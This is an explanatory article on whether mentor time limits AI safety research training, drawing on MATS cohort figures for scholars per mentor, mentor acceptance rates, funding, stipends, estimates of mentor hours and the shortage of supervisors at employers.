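# Mentor supply and scholars per mentor in AI safety training

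## What do mentors do, and how could their number limit training?

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Most people who train as researchers in the field do so in short programmes, where an established researcher, the mentor, supervises a few newcomers while also holding a research job. Many writers think mentors are scarce and that this limits how many researchers the field can train. Judging that claim requires knowing what a mentor does for a newcomer and what else a programme needs to offer a place.

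The best-documented programme is MATS. It began in late 2021 as SERI MATS, which MATS described in 2023 as a joint initiative of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. For years the letters stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, but MATS's *Frequently asked questions* now gives Machine Alignment Transparency and Security. In its call for the Winter 2027 cohort, MATS reported 631 alumni and more than 100 mentors, some from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind and some from smaller research groups. Nearly all the figures on how the programme works come from MATS itself, some of them from recruiting or fundraising material.

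### How MATS works

A cohort is one intake of participants and their mentors. MATS called the participants scholars for most of its history and now mostly calls them fellows. It moved to three cohorts a year in 2026, and the Winter 2027 cohort runs full time for 12 weeks in Berkeley and London. Applicants need no experience in AI safety. They apply first to a broad track, such as empirical research or policy, and then to streams within it. A stream is one mentor or mentoring team and its scholars. Applicants and streams rank each other, and MATS uses both rankings to make each successful applicant a single offer.

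Scholars receive $1,600 a week, housing, weekday meals and money for computing. Each works on a research project, usually writes a plan halfway through, and presents the results at the end. Scholars with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can then continue for another 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of those who apply are accepted.

The newcomers are often new only to AI safety. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that MATS accepted 63 of 429 applicants. Almost half of the 63 were students, and 28% had a PhD or were working on one. If MATS had not existed, 24% might have done alignment research alone, without a mentor, and 21% might have worked on something else at a technology company.

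Philanthropists fund MATS. The donations listed on its *Financial Transparency* page add up to about $20.9 million in cash for 2025. About $20.0 million of that came from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and its main backer, the foundation Good Ventures.

MATS picks its mentors first and then looks for scholars who suit them. Rocket and colleagues give two reasons. Funders' enthusiasm for the mentors partly determines how much money the programme gets, and, more importantly in their view, a mentor is the best judge of who can contribute to that mentor's research. In Winter 2023-24, individual mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants. Some applicants with perfect scores on a programming test got no place, while two mentors took a disproportionate share of the lower-scoring scholars. Rocket, Gil and colleagues report in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that,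 one cohort earlier, one mentor found no applicant who met the standard and took nobody. A place at MATS, meaning one funded position for a scholar, is therefore tied to a particular mentor, and a good applicant whom that mentor does not want cannot fill it.

### What a mentor adds to a course

A reading course can teach the field's concepts to almost any number of people. MATS assigned one, called Alignment 201, to its Summer 2023 scholars. About a quarter of them attended none of the discussion groups, partly because many mentors had assigned their own reading, and MATS dropped the course for the next cohort. A reading course also can't give scholars feedback on their own half-formed projects, which is much of what they need.

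The mentor's influence starts with the choice of project. About a quarter of the Summer 2023 scholars had complete control over their research direction, another quarter picked from a list or were assigned a project, and the rest fell somewhere in between. Mentors then give feedback on scholars' ideas. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave (2024) discusses how people become research leads, who come up with ideas and decide which are worth pursuing. Gleave points out that testing an idea can easily take six months, whereas an experienced mentor should have an immediate sense of how promising it is. A student who proposes an idea every week can therefore get feedback weekly rather than every six months.

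Students are supposed to develop research taste along the way, meaning judgement about which questions are worth pursuing and when to drop them. Gleave advises learning to predict what good researchers will say about a project, and why. It is hard to tell how much taste students develop in ten or twelve weeks. Scholars in Winter 2023-24 rated their own taste 1.35 points higher on a ten-point scale at the end than at the start, a smaller gain than they reported for breadth of knowledge (1.93). These self-ratings may not match their actual improvement.

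Mentors also vouch for their scholars. Their endorsement counts towards admission to the extension, and Rocket and colleagues noted in 2023 that their evaluations might reach outside grantmakers too. Employers presumably also care what mentors think. More than 60% of the Winter 2023-24 scholars still saw their publication record as an obstacle when they finished, and for someone with few papers, a recommendation from a known researcher who has watched them work may be the best evidence available. But a scholar may hide problems from a mentor who will evaluate them, which is one reason MATS also employs research managers, who meet scholars regularly to discuss planning and obstacles.

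Scholars value mentoring highly, but they also value their peers. In Summer 2023, 61% said that at least half the value of MATS came from their mentor. In Winter 2023-24, 38% called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme, and half of the rest chose their fellow scholars.

### The hours, and what they cost

Scholars in Winter 2023-24 estimated how long their mentor spent communicating with them each week. The median was 2.0 hours and the mean 3.0, so some scholars got far more than others. One had a mentor who read updates daily and sent ideas several times a week. Another, who worked remotely, was down to one 20- to 30-minute meeting a week near the end. MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week from their mentor, plus messages.

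Over a ten-week research phase, the median comes to 20 hours per scholar, which is a rough guide to the load on mentors. It can overstate mentors' time, because when three scholars share an hour-long project meeting, each reports an hour but the mentor has spent only one. It can also understate it, because scholars may not count the time a mentor spends alone with their drafts, and they do not see the time mentors spend reading applications.

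MATS also asked the mentors what they would have given up to take on one more scholar. Progress on their own projects was an answer for 95%, and time for their other scholars was an answer for 20%, with some mentors giving both. These percentages don't measure how much time each mentor would have lost. A researcher who can manage only four or five hours of hard thinking a day might fit a meeting into the remaining hours and lose very little, while another might lose a whole afternoon, and both would be in the 95%. Still, almost every mentor expected to lose some research progress, and MATS selects mentors largely because it values their research. The 20% might well rise if mentors took on more scholars, because most of them had received fewer places than they asked for.

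### When mentors limit the number of places

A simple model helps to show when any of this restricts training. A programme can offer only as many places as its scarcest input allows:

places = the smallest of (H ÷ h), (B ÷ c), S and A

Here H is the weekly hours that approved mentors can give, and h is the weekly hours each scholar needs. B is the budget, and c is the cost per scholar. S is the number of scholars the staff and offices can handle, and A is the number of suitable applicants. The smallest of H/h, B/c, S and A is the binding constraint, so only more of that input would mean more scholars.

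In an invented example, Programme A has 20 approved mentors with five hours a week each, and Programme B has 40 mentors with the same hours. Both spend $40,000 per scholar, close to the $40,800 that Ryan Kidd, a co-executive director of MATS, quoted for each additional fellow when raising money for 2026.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Mentor hours ÷ hours per scholar | 100 ÷ 2 = 50 | 200 ÷ 2 = 100 |
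| Budget ÷ cost per scholar | $4.0m ÷ $40,000 = 100 | $2.4m ÷ $40,000 = 60 |
| Staff and office capacity | 80 | 80 |
| Suitable applicants | 120 | 120 |
| Places | 50 | 60 |

Programme A is limited by its number of mentors. It would still train only 50 people if its budget doubled, but two more mentors would make room for five more scholars. Programme B is limited by money, so ten extra mentors would change nothing, while $400,000 would pay for ten extra scholars. Both programmes reject at least half of their suitable applicants, so nobody could tell from the rejections alone which one was short of mentors.

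In real programmes, the inputs depend on one another. At MATS, better-regarded mentors bring in more money, and an applicant is suitable only if a mentor thinks so. Constraints can also differ between streams, with one mentor out of hours and another waiting for funding. This may be why Rocket and colleagues described MATS as "bottlenecked on scholar funding and mentor time". A programme can also lack suitable applicants even when many people apply. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet many of the fellowships still take fewer people than they have room for.

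### Three different shortages

"Mentorship bottleneck" can refer to three different shortages, which call for different remedies. Too few researchers may be willing to mentor, plenty may be willing but programmes judge too few of them good enough, or the organisations that hire the graduates may have too few supervisors.

If researchers are unwilling to mentor, a programme has to make mentoring easier or more rewarding for them. MATS tries to do this by handling funding, housing and logistics, and by pointing out that mentors gain research help and practice in supervising.

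If the selection standard limits mentor numbers, more volunteers will help only if they meet it or the programme lowers it. MATS assesses much more than teaching ability, so it can turn down a patient, generous supervisor. Its executives consider how far a candidate's research agenda would reduce catastrophic risk from AI, what experts they trust think of the candidate, and how much research and mentoring experience the candidate has. They also consider which mentors they have already selected, because another mentor on a popular agenda may add less than the first on a neglected one.

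The model does not include a shortage of supervisors at employers, which extra training places could make worse. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish programmes in 2026 alone, and those who find jobs will need someone to direct their work. Raemon (2021), in *Mentorship, Management, and Mysterious Old Wizards*, warned that people easily mistake a lack of mentors, who help others learn skills and plan careers, for a lack of managers, who work out what an organisation needs done and who should do it. *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, by the training organisation BlueDot, reports that hiring managers at more than ten organisations said they struggled to find people who could lead work independently. Organisations short of supervisors would say this, but so would most other employers, so it is only weak evidence of a supervisor shortage.

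### How the claim was first argued

Early discussions mixed these meanings. In August 2023, Berggren (2023) posted *What's causing mentorship bottlenecks?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Berggren observed that organisations were turning away applicants who seemed qualified, and that graduate schools were about as selective but gave their students more mentoring. Berggren asked why mentoring was so scarce when donors were putting a lot of money into building the community.

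Ben Garfinkel said that the summer fellowship at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, accepted something like 5% of applicants and had to reject people who seemed really promising. This shows a surplus of good applicants, but not that too few mentors caused it, since a shortage of money or staff could have led to the same rejections.

Replying to *What's causing mentorship bottlenecks?*, Abby Hoskin argued that the field was young and had few experts, interest in it had jumped, and everyone wanted the experts to spend their time on research and "not just mentor newcomers". That limits how many people can be mentored in any year. Her argument fits the opportunity costs that MATS mentors later reported, but she gave no numbers, and the limit could have been well above the number of places that programmes were funding. Another reply blamed a lack of founders. It argued that a mentorship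 programme needs somebody who knows the subject and can also run an organisation, and that most people who know the subject would rather work on it.

The 2024 exchange under Gleave's post was about how much contact a beginner needs. Gleave had written that "mentor-time is hard to come by", because few people can teach others how to generate and evaluate research ideas and also give enough time to it. Gleave thought that comments on a document every three months would probably not be enough, and that most people needed at least an hour every other week. One commenter called this "pretty false", saying that programmes like MATS were popular with mentors as well as entrants, that MATS seemed to add good mentors every six months, and that very many researchers would happily give 30 minutes a week.

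Thirty minutes a week is the same as an hour every other week, so the two agreed on the amount of mentoring, but they disagreed about how many capable people would provide it. Someone else then pointed out that MATS mentoring is often weekly but short, while a PhD supervisor stays for years, and research taste probably takes years to develop. At Gleave's minimum, a four-year PhD includes about 100 hours of contact, compared with 20 for the median MATS scholar over ten weeks. The first commenter guessed that many MATS mentors would gladly continue after the program, but knew of no figures.

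The extension now provides some of that extra time. MATS (2026) reported in January that about 75% of fellows continued into it, and that it includes mentoring. A mentor who takes on a scholar for 12 weeks may well supervise them for nine months or more, though less often.

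## How many mentors are there, and how many scholars does each take?

MATS's first full-scale cohort, in Summer 2022, had 31 scholars and 7 mentors, or 4.4 scholars per mentor. For Summer 2026, MATS announced 120 scholars and 100 mentors, or 1.2 scholars per mentor. That is almost four times as many scholars and fourteen times as many mentors as in 2022.

All the figures in the table below come from MATS. Most are from its short cohort descriptions: *Summer 2022*, *Winter 2023*, *Summer 2023*, *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*. The Summer 2024 figures are from its profile of a former scholar, *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport*, the Winter 2024-25 figures are from its account of how it selects mentors, and the Winter 2026 figures are from its post about the cohort's closing symposium (MATS, 2026). The table stops at Summer 2026 because MATS's *Autumn 2026* gives no totals.

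| Cohort | Scholars | Mentors | Scholars per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2022-23 | 58 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023-24 | 63 | 20 or 23 | 3.2 or 2.7 |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | about 2.3 |
| Winter 2024-25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | over 50 | 1.7 or less |
| Summer 2026 | about 120 | about 100 | about 1.2 |

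Winter 2023-24 has two mentor numbers because Rocket and colleagues give 20 at the start of their retrospective and later list 23 by name, without explaining the difference. The Summer 2026 numbers are rounded and date from before the cohort began. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), an analysis of the cohort's admissions, reports that MATS made 126 offers. A companion analysis, *MATS fellow selection* (2026), notes that three streams dropped out before or during the programme. Neither correction moves the ratio of scholars to mentors far from 1.2.

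The mentor column adds up to about 345, but many mentors return, so far fewer people have mentored for MATS. Seven of the 23 mentors listed for Winter 2023-24 had mentored in an earlier cohort. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had worked with about 60 MATS scholars by the time he advertised his Summer 2026 stream.

### Could a change in counting explain the fall?

If two researchers jointly supervise two scholars, the ratio of scholars to mentors is 1 when MATS counts both researchers and 2 when it counts the pair as one mentor. Switching from counting pairs to counting individuals could therefore lower the ratio even if nobody's workload had changed.

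There are some signs that MATS changed how it counts mentors. When it reported scholars per mentor for Winter 2024-25, it counted co-mentors as one, but it did not say whether it counted the total of 38 mentors the same way. The 57 mentors for Summer 2025 are probably individuals, since a commenter on MATS's post about mentor selection counted 55 on the MATS website.

The Summer 2026 "megastream" also included co-mentoring. Dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the safety research group Redwood Research and other organisations pitched projects to scholars. Each project had a primary mentor, and other supervisors could join as co-mentors. Some co-mentors were as involved as the primary mentor and others came to meetings only as needed, a difference that a simple count of mentors would miss.

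Differences in counting probably explain only part of the fall from 2.0 to 1.2 scholars per mentor. Suppose the 38 mentors in Winter 2024-25 include each pair as one mentor, while the 100 in Summer 2026 include every individual. For the Summer 2026 ratio to be 2.0 as well, those 100 people would have to count as 60 mentors under the older rule. This would require 40 pairs and 20 people working alone, so 80 of the 100 would be co-mentoring. If they worked in teams of three, each counted as one mentor, it would require 20 teams and 40 people working alone. Either is possible, but both involve a lot of co-mentoring, and several of the Summer 2026 streams had a single mentor.

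Counting pairs of mentors as one can't explain the earlier fall from 4.4 to 2.0 scholars per mentor. If MATS did count this way in Winter 2024-25, the ratio would have looked higher.

The average probably fell mostly because MATS added mentors much faster than scholars, though a shift between research areas could also have lowered it. In Winter 2024-25, interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, had 2.6 scholars per mentor, governance had 1.3, and the other three areas fell between them. Even if every mentor in Summer 2026 had worked on governance, the old governance ratio would have given an average of 1.3, and 107 of the 126 offers went to people who had applied to the empirical track.

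### Why the average misleads

In Winter 2024-25, the median scholar's mentor had three scholars, more than the average of 2.0 scholars per mentor.

The two numbers differ because counting by scholar includes a mentor once for each of their scholars. If three mentors have 1, 1 and 4 scholars, the mean is 2 scholars per mentor. But four of the six scholars share the same mentor, so the median scholar's mentor has 4 scholars.

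Averaging over scholars instead of mentors also gives a higher number. In the example, it is (1 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4) ÷ 6 = 3. In general:

average seen by scholars = m + v ÷ m

Here m is the mean number of scholars per mentor and v is the variance, which measures how unevenly the scholars are spread. In the example, m and v are both 2, which gives 3 again. The two averages are equal only when every mentor has the same number of scholars.

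At MATS, the mean and the median moved in opposite directions between Summer 2024 and Winter 2024-25. The mean number of scholars per mentor fell from about 2.3 to 2.0, while the number of scholars under the median scholar's mentor rose from 2 to 3. More mentors had between three and five scholars than before. The typical scholar was therefore sharing a mentor with one more person, although the cohort totals alone would suggest less sharing. However, MATS had not yet finalised the numbers, and it counted some pairs of people as one mentor with three scholars.

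MATS deliberately divides scholars unevenly among mentors. Rocket and colleagues explain that it might give an experienced mentor four places before giving a less experienced one a single place. The most uneven case in Winter 2023-24 was Nanda, who took 30 people into a month of remote training and kept 10 of them, almost a sixth of the cohort, for the main research phase. Excluding Nanda and his scholars, the number of scholars per mentor falls from 3.2 to 2.8, or from 2.7 to 2.4 if there were 23 mentors.

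The Summer 2026 ratio of 1.2 scholars per mentor is consistent with very different cohorts. Ninety mentors could have had one scholar each and ten mentors three each, so that a quarter of the scholars shared a mentor with two others. Or 60 lead mentors could have had two scholars each, with 40 co-mentors helping. Every scholar would then have shared a lead mentor, but many would also have had a co-mentor to ask.

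### How many researchers could mentor?

Nobody appears to have published a count of the researchers able to mentor in AI safety. Any count would depend on the standard used, since a researcher may be good enough to mentor a student on a part-time project but not to mentor at MATS.

The size of the field gives a rough idea of how many mentors there are. Rocket and colleagues estimated that it had about 500 technical researchers around the time of their Winter 2023-24 cohort. That estimate is almost three years old and leaves out people who work on governance, so the field is probably much larger now. But it also includes newcomers who couldn't supervise anyone, so the number of good mentors may still be well below 500.

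Demand is easier to quantify. In the projection quoted earlier, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows finish programmes in 2026. MATS's Winter and Summer cohorts that year total about 207 people, or 8% to 10% of the projected number. Even with its Autumn cohort, MATS trains a small minority of fellows, and other programmes may assign mentors quite differently.

Still, MATS's ratios show what the projection would require. Call one mentor's work in one cohort an assignment:

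| Scholars per mentor | Assignments for 2,000 to 2,500 fellows |
|---|---|
| 1.2 (MATS, Summer 2026) | about 1,700 to 2,100 |
| 2.0 (MATS, Winter 2024-25) | 1,000 to 1,250 |
| 4.4 (MATS, Summer 2022) | about 450 to 560 |

One person can take on several mentoring assignments a year. But even if everyone mentored twice, a ratio of 2.0 scholars per mentor would require 500 to 625 people, at least as many as Rocket and colleagues estimated were in the whole technical field. Either the field has grown a lot since then, or other programmes have more scholars per mentor than MATS does now, or they use mentors whom that estimate left out. All three are plausible.

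Adding up every programme's mentor list would not give the total number of mentors, because programmes draw on some of the same people. Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, ran the Astra Fellowship and the Visiting Researchers Program at the same time as MATS ran its Winter 2023-24 cohort. Some MATS mentors said they would otherwise have mentored for a different programme that winter.

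### How many hours would it take?

Hours are a better measure of the load than assignments, because a co-mentor who drops in occasionally and a mentor with five scholars both count as one assignment. A simple estimate is:

mentor hours = fellows × hours per week × weeks × mentors per meeting ÷ fellows per meeting

The median MATS scholar reported two hours a week of one-to-one meetings, or 24 mentor hours per fellow over 12 weeks. At that rate, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would need 48,000 to 60,000 mentor hours, which is the full-time work of about 27 to 33 people at 1,800 hours a year.

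This assumes that every programme lasts as long and provides as much mentor time as MATS, which many part-time programmes probably do not. Each of the other rows in the table below changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Mentor hours | Full-time years |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours a week, one to one, for 12 weeks | 48,000 to 60,000 | 27 to 33 |
| One hour a week, the minimum MATS tells fellows to expect | 24,000 to 30,000 | 13 to 17 |
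| Three hours a week, the mean in Winter 2023-24 | 72,000 to 90,000 | 40 to 50 |
| Three fellows in every meeting | 16,000 to 20,000 | 9 to 11 |
| Two mentors in every meeting | 96,000 to 120,000 | 53 to 67 |
| Three quarters of fellows continue for 26 weeks at one hour a week | 87,000 to 109,000 | 48 to 60 |

Group meetings reduce mentors' time per scholar the most, but few mentors do everything in groups. One MATS stream in Summer 2026, on the theory of when people can justifiably trust AI systems, offered each scholar a weekly hour alone with the mentor, plus a two-hour weekly group meeting. With three scholars, this would take the mentor five hours a week. Arthur Conmy, another mentor in that cohort, scheduled only a one-hour weekly group meeting, which would take him the same time with one scholar as with four, though he often arranged extra meetings with individual scholars.

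Extensions, by contrast, increase total mentor time by about 80% in the last row, even with the assumption that continuing fellows meet their mentor half as often as before. That row uses the MATS rate, at which about three quarters of fellows continue. Most of the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows may not have the option to extend, so the row is closer to an upper bound than a forecast.

These figures exclude the time mentors spend choosing scholars. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that in Summer 2026, MATS filtered its 2,203 applications centrally and passed 804 applicants to the streams. The streams invited 519 of them to a work test or interview and ranked 189. If a mentor spent half an hour on each of the 519, that would add about two hours of mentor time per offer. The real figure may be higher because applicants could apply to several streams, although some mentors have assistants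 who can do part of this work.

The 48,000 to 60,000 hours in the first row would take about 5% to 7% of each person's working time if 500 researchers shared them equally. If only 100 people were good enough to mentor, each would have to give 480 to 600 hours a year, or around 30% of a full-time job. The same number of trainees could therefore be a small burden on the field or a serious one on its best researchers, depending on how many people the programmes are willing to accept as mentors.

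## Is it mentor time that limits the number of places?

MATS once accepted nearly everyone who offered to mentor. In a comment under his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd put the acceptance rate for mentors at 100% in Summer 2022. After the Summer 2023 cohort, which had 15 mentors, he said MATS had turned down only about two of the people who expressed interest. In its theory of change, MATS wrote, "We believe that our limiting constraint is mentor time."

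But a programme that accepts every mentor can still be short of money. By Winter 2023-24, the mentors at MATS wanted more scholars than the programme could pay for.

### The stipend cut

Rocket and colleagues describe MATS as "funding-constrained" that winter and explain that it could not admit as many scholars as its mentors would have liked. To make the money go further, MATS lowered the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, after asking former scholars what they would have accepted. The average was $13.50 an hour, and 35% would have come unpaid. Among the rest, the average was $21.79. A stipend of $30 would have satisfied 85% of respondents, but the survey covered only former scholars, so it missed anyone whom the pay had put off.

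Rocket and colleagues estimate that the stipend cut made room for about 18 more scholars, in a cohort of 63. The arithmetic roughly works if stipends had their own budget, because the money that pays 63 people $30 an hour would pay about 47 people $40 an hour. A separate organisation, AI Safety Support, did provide the stipends. The savings would have funded fewer extra places if they also had to cover housing and offices.

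Money limited the number of places in that cohort. Even with the extra scholars, mentors got fewer than they wanted, so MATS could expand just by reducing the cost per scholar. That would have been impossible if mentors had already had as many scholars as they could take.

Mentoring still displaced some research, since 74% of the mentors who answered a survey took the time from projects they were already pursuing. This may be why MATS kept calling mentor time the limiting constraint, but mentoring can displace research even when something else limits the number of places.

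### 87 applicants for the Winter 2024-25 cohort

A year later, MATS had far more offers of mentoring than it could use. For Winter 2024-25, 87 prospective mentors applied. The application form asked how many scholars each expected to accept on average, and the answers added up to 223, but MATS planned to admit 80.

MATS asked outside advisers to help it choose mentors. It listed about 100 potential advisers, invited about 30 and recruited 12, who came from safety nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Advisers mostly rated applicants in their own field. For each applicant, they gave a score from 1 to 10, a minimum and an ideal number of scholars, and their confidence in the rating. They also declared conflicts of interest. The median applicant got four reviews.

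As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted applicants with an average of 7 or more. It also took some between 5 and 7, to make the research more varied and to offset any biases the advisers shared. It then set the number of scholars for each mentor using the advisers' recommendations and, for returning mentors, ratings from research managers and former scholars. The result was 38 mentors.

MATS may have rejected some capable mentors because their field was crowded. It accepted 11 of the 18 applicants who worked on overseeing and controlling AI systems, but only 7 of the 24 who worked on interpretability. It had decided after the previous winter to reduce interpretability's share of the programme.

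The ratings also depend on who the advisers are. Half of the 12 worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and only one worked on agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems). A commenter under *AI safety undervalues founders* complained that MATS had removed nearly all the mentors working on the real problems in technical alignment and replaced them with people working on easier ones. Someone who agrees will think that good mentors are scarcer at MATS than its application numbers suggest, and that MATS has been turning some away.

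### How much mentoring was really going unused?

Mentor applicants were willing to supervise 223 scholars, 143 more than the 80 MATS had places for. This difference overstates the unused supply, because the 223 includes scholars requested by mentor applicants whom MATS would not have accepted however large the program was.

MATS did not report how many scholars the 38 successful applicants had asked for. If they asked for the average, about 2.6 each, the total was about 97. If they were more experienced and asked for 3.5 each, the total was 133. So approved mentors may have had room for between 20 and 50 more scholars than MATS planned to admit, a much smaller surplus than 143.

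Even that may be too high. Some accepted mentors took fewer scholars than MATS offered them. MATS gave the spare places to other mentors and went to its waiting list, but the cohort still ended at 77 scholars, three short of the target. MATS wrote that it had been less successful than it hoped at bringing in more mentors and scholars. If it had a large reserve of approved mentors ready to start, three more places should have been easy to fill. But people offered a place late may have made other plans, and a shortfall of three in 80 is small.

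The number of approved mentors isn't fixed, either. MATS chose its cut-offs of 5 and 7 partly to get good mentors and partly to end up with about 80 scholars. With money for 120 scholars, it might have approved more of the people between 5 and 7. Whether there are enough mentors therefore depends on the standard they have to meet. At MATS's standard that winter, there was probably enough mentor time for the planned cohort and some growth, but not for a cohort of 223.

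### More applications, and a lower acceptance rate

Mentor applications kept rising. For Summer 2025, MATS had 115 prospective mentors and used 57 of them. Kidd gave an acceptance rate of 27% for Winter 2026. In the table, the rates for the three middle cohorts are the number of mentors divided by the number of applicants.

| Cohort | Applied to mentor | Mentors | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
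| Summer 2022 | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| Summer 2023 | about 17 | 15 | about 88% |
| Winter 2024-25 | 87 | 38 | 44% |
| Summer 2025 | 115 | 57 | 50% |
| Winter 2026 | – | over 50 | 27% |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the others. With an acceptance rate of 27%, more than 50 mentors would mean at least 185 applications, over twice as many as a year earlier. Kidd's growth rate for mentor applications, 1.5 times a year, would give only about 130. Some teams may have applied once and then supplied several mentors, which could explain the mismatch. The fall in the acceptance rate since 2022 is too large to explain this way, but the exact rates for single cohorts aren't reliable.

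In November 2025, Kidd compared that growth rate with the field's own. Mentor applications were growing by 50% a year, and scholar applications faster still, but the number of researchers working in the field was growing by only 25% a year. Over four years, those rates would multiply mentor applications by five and researchers by about 2.4. Kidd concluded that the main constraints on the field's growth were training programmes and founders of new organisations. He labelled the post as opinion with less support than he would like, and noted that he runs a training programme himself.

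The comparison is weaker than it looks, because mentor applications can grow without adding usable mentor time. MATS became better known, and some of the new applicants may have had no chance of being accepted. The number of scholars per mentor at MATS is better evidence that mentors weren't scarce. It fell from 2.0 in Winter 2024-25 to about 1.2 in Summer 2026, whereas a programme short of mentors would give each one as many scholars as they could handle.

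### Is money still the limit?

MATS has more money than it did in 2023. When raising funds for 2026, Kidd called it "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" but asked for more money to expand the summer and winter cohorts to 120 fellows each and add a third cohort in the autumn. At $40,800 per additional fellow, expanding the first two cohorts from 100 to 120 fellows each would cost about $1.6 million.

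MATS carried out much of this expansion. The summer cohort reached its target, and MATS added its first autumn cohort, but the winter cohort had only 87 fellows. MATS evidently found enough mentors for an extra cohort, though some may have mentored more than once that year.

MATS has also reversed the stipend cut, raising the stipend from $5,000 a month for Autumn 2026 to $6,400 for Winter 2027. That is $40 an hour at the 160 hours a month MATS used for its 2023 figures, although inflation has reduced what it buys. Technical fellows can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing. For a cohort of 120 over three months, the increase of $1,400 a month costs about $500,000, enough for 12 more fellows at Kidd's price per fellow. MATS chose more scholars over higher pay in 2023 but has now chosen higher pay. It may have needed to pay more to attract the applicants it wanted, but it probably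 would not have raised the stipend if a shortage of funding were the only thing keeping good applicants out.

The admissions figures for Summer 2026 don't show whether mentors, money or offices determined the size of the cohort. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that streams ranked 189 applicants, 63 of whom got no offer and went on a waiting list. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* explains that the size of the cohort limits offers but not rankings. Some mentor considered each of those 63 people good enough to rank, but mentors didn't necessarily have time for 63 more scholars. A mentor with one place might rank three people in case the first two go elsewhere.

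Donors may soon have much more to give. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, notes that Anthropic went public in the autumn of 2026, which could make it easier for employees to donate. But Chen suspects that the field's big donors have much of their wealth tied up in AI, so a crash in AI companies' valuations could cut their giving. MATS might then again have mentors it lacks the money to use.

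### Why would a fellowship leave places empty?

Some other programmes seem to be limited by neither mentors nor money. The review of AI safety hiring that found unfilled places at many fellowships also covered 15 to 20 in governance and policy. Most of these had plenty of applicants, but at least a few had unfilled places. The reviewer, who had not yet published the underlying data, thought these programmes might be struggling to find people who met their basic requirements.

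If "room" includes a willing mentor and a stipend, then a shortage of suitable applicants limits these fellowships. This can be true even at an acceptance rate below 3%, if most applicants are far from what the programme wants. The shortage could also come from reviewers who had only a few minutes for each application and rejected people who would have done well. Strong applicants may also hold several offers, so a programme learns too late that it has a place to fill. More mentors would not help in any of these cases, except perhaps by giving applicants a wider choice of projects.

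### Employers are short of supervisors

The shortage of experienced people seems more serious once graduates of these programmes start looking for jobs. For MATS, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. He found that technical organisations had too few senior people to supervise juniors, even where they had money to hire. Each senior researcher could supervise only a limited number of juniors before the quality of supervision fell, and organisations worried about growing faster than their senior staff could handle.

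According to Teichman, this makes employers extremely selective. They can't spare anyone to train a newcomer, so they look for people who can work with little supervision from the start. They also rely heavily on having worked with a candidate before, or on a recommendation from a researcher they trust, because a bad hire takes up supervision time that is already scarce. Some employers found a three-month fellowship project too short to show whether a researcher is truly independent or does well only under close supervision.

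Teichman's report summarises impressions and gives no count of how many interviewees reported each problem. He conducted and analysed all the interviews himself. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, mostly on the technical side, so the governance findings come from fewer interviews. MATS also trains the kind of people the report recommends training. The main finding is still plausible, and BlueDot heard something similar from hiring managers, but the report can't show how large the shortage is.

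The selectivity may have another cause. Interviewees told Teichman that senior engineers were much better than juniors at using AI tools, because they notice when AI-written code is badly designed. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. An employer who thinks this way might hire few juniors even with plenty of supervisors, and the interviews don't separate the two explanations.

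Supervisors are also not scarce everywhere. Some larger organisations had the capacity to grow but couldn't because of internal headcount limits. A critic of *AI safety undervalues founders* argued that big employers such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind can take in "tons of talent". If so, the shortage of supervisors may mainly affect smaller organisations, where one or two senior people direct everyone's work.

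### How can there be too many mentors and too few supervisors?

A researcher with no time to supervise an employee can still be an eager mentor, because mentoring takes far fewer hours. In the stream descriptions for MATS's Autumn 2026 cohort, mentors typically offer a one-hour meeting each week, plus messages. One biosecurity mentor offers two half-hour meetings a week but will not debug code. Another offers 30 to 60 minutes and expects a postdoctoral researcher or PhD student in the group to help the fellow as well.

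Mentoring one scholar for an hour a week over 12 weeks takes 12 hours. Suppose, for illustration, that a new employee needs three hours a week from a senior colleague for 46 weeks of the year. That is 138 hours, enough to mentor 11 scholars. Ten researchers with an hour a week to spare could mentor ten scholars, but none of them would have the three hours a week needed to supervise a new employee properly.

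The mentor also takes less risk than an employer. MATS pays and houses the scholar, research managers handle part of the planning, and the arrangement ends after three months unless both sides want an extension. An employer has to pay a salary and find useful work for the person after the first project.

The shortage of supervisors may even increase the number of people who want to mentor. Employers trust candidates they have worked with, and a fellowship lets them assess a possible hire at length while someone else pays. Teichman describes fellowships as an important hiring pipeline for this reason. A lab that can hire only one junior might mentor four and choose the best. Some of the growth in mentor applications could come from employers becoming choosier, though MATS has not published data on why mentors apply.

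If this is right, paying for more places will not by itself produce more working researchers. So far, most MATS alumni have found work in the field. Kidd reported that 80% of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety, and MATS now gives 75% for those from before 2026, which includes more recent graduates. But MATS is unusually selective and well connected, so graduates of other programmes would probably struggle to find work first.

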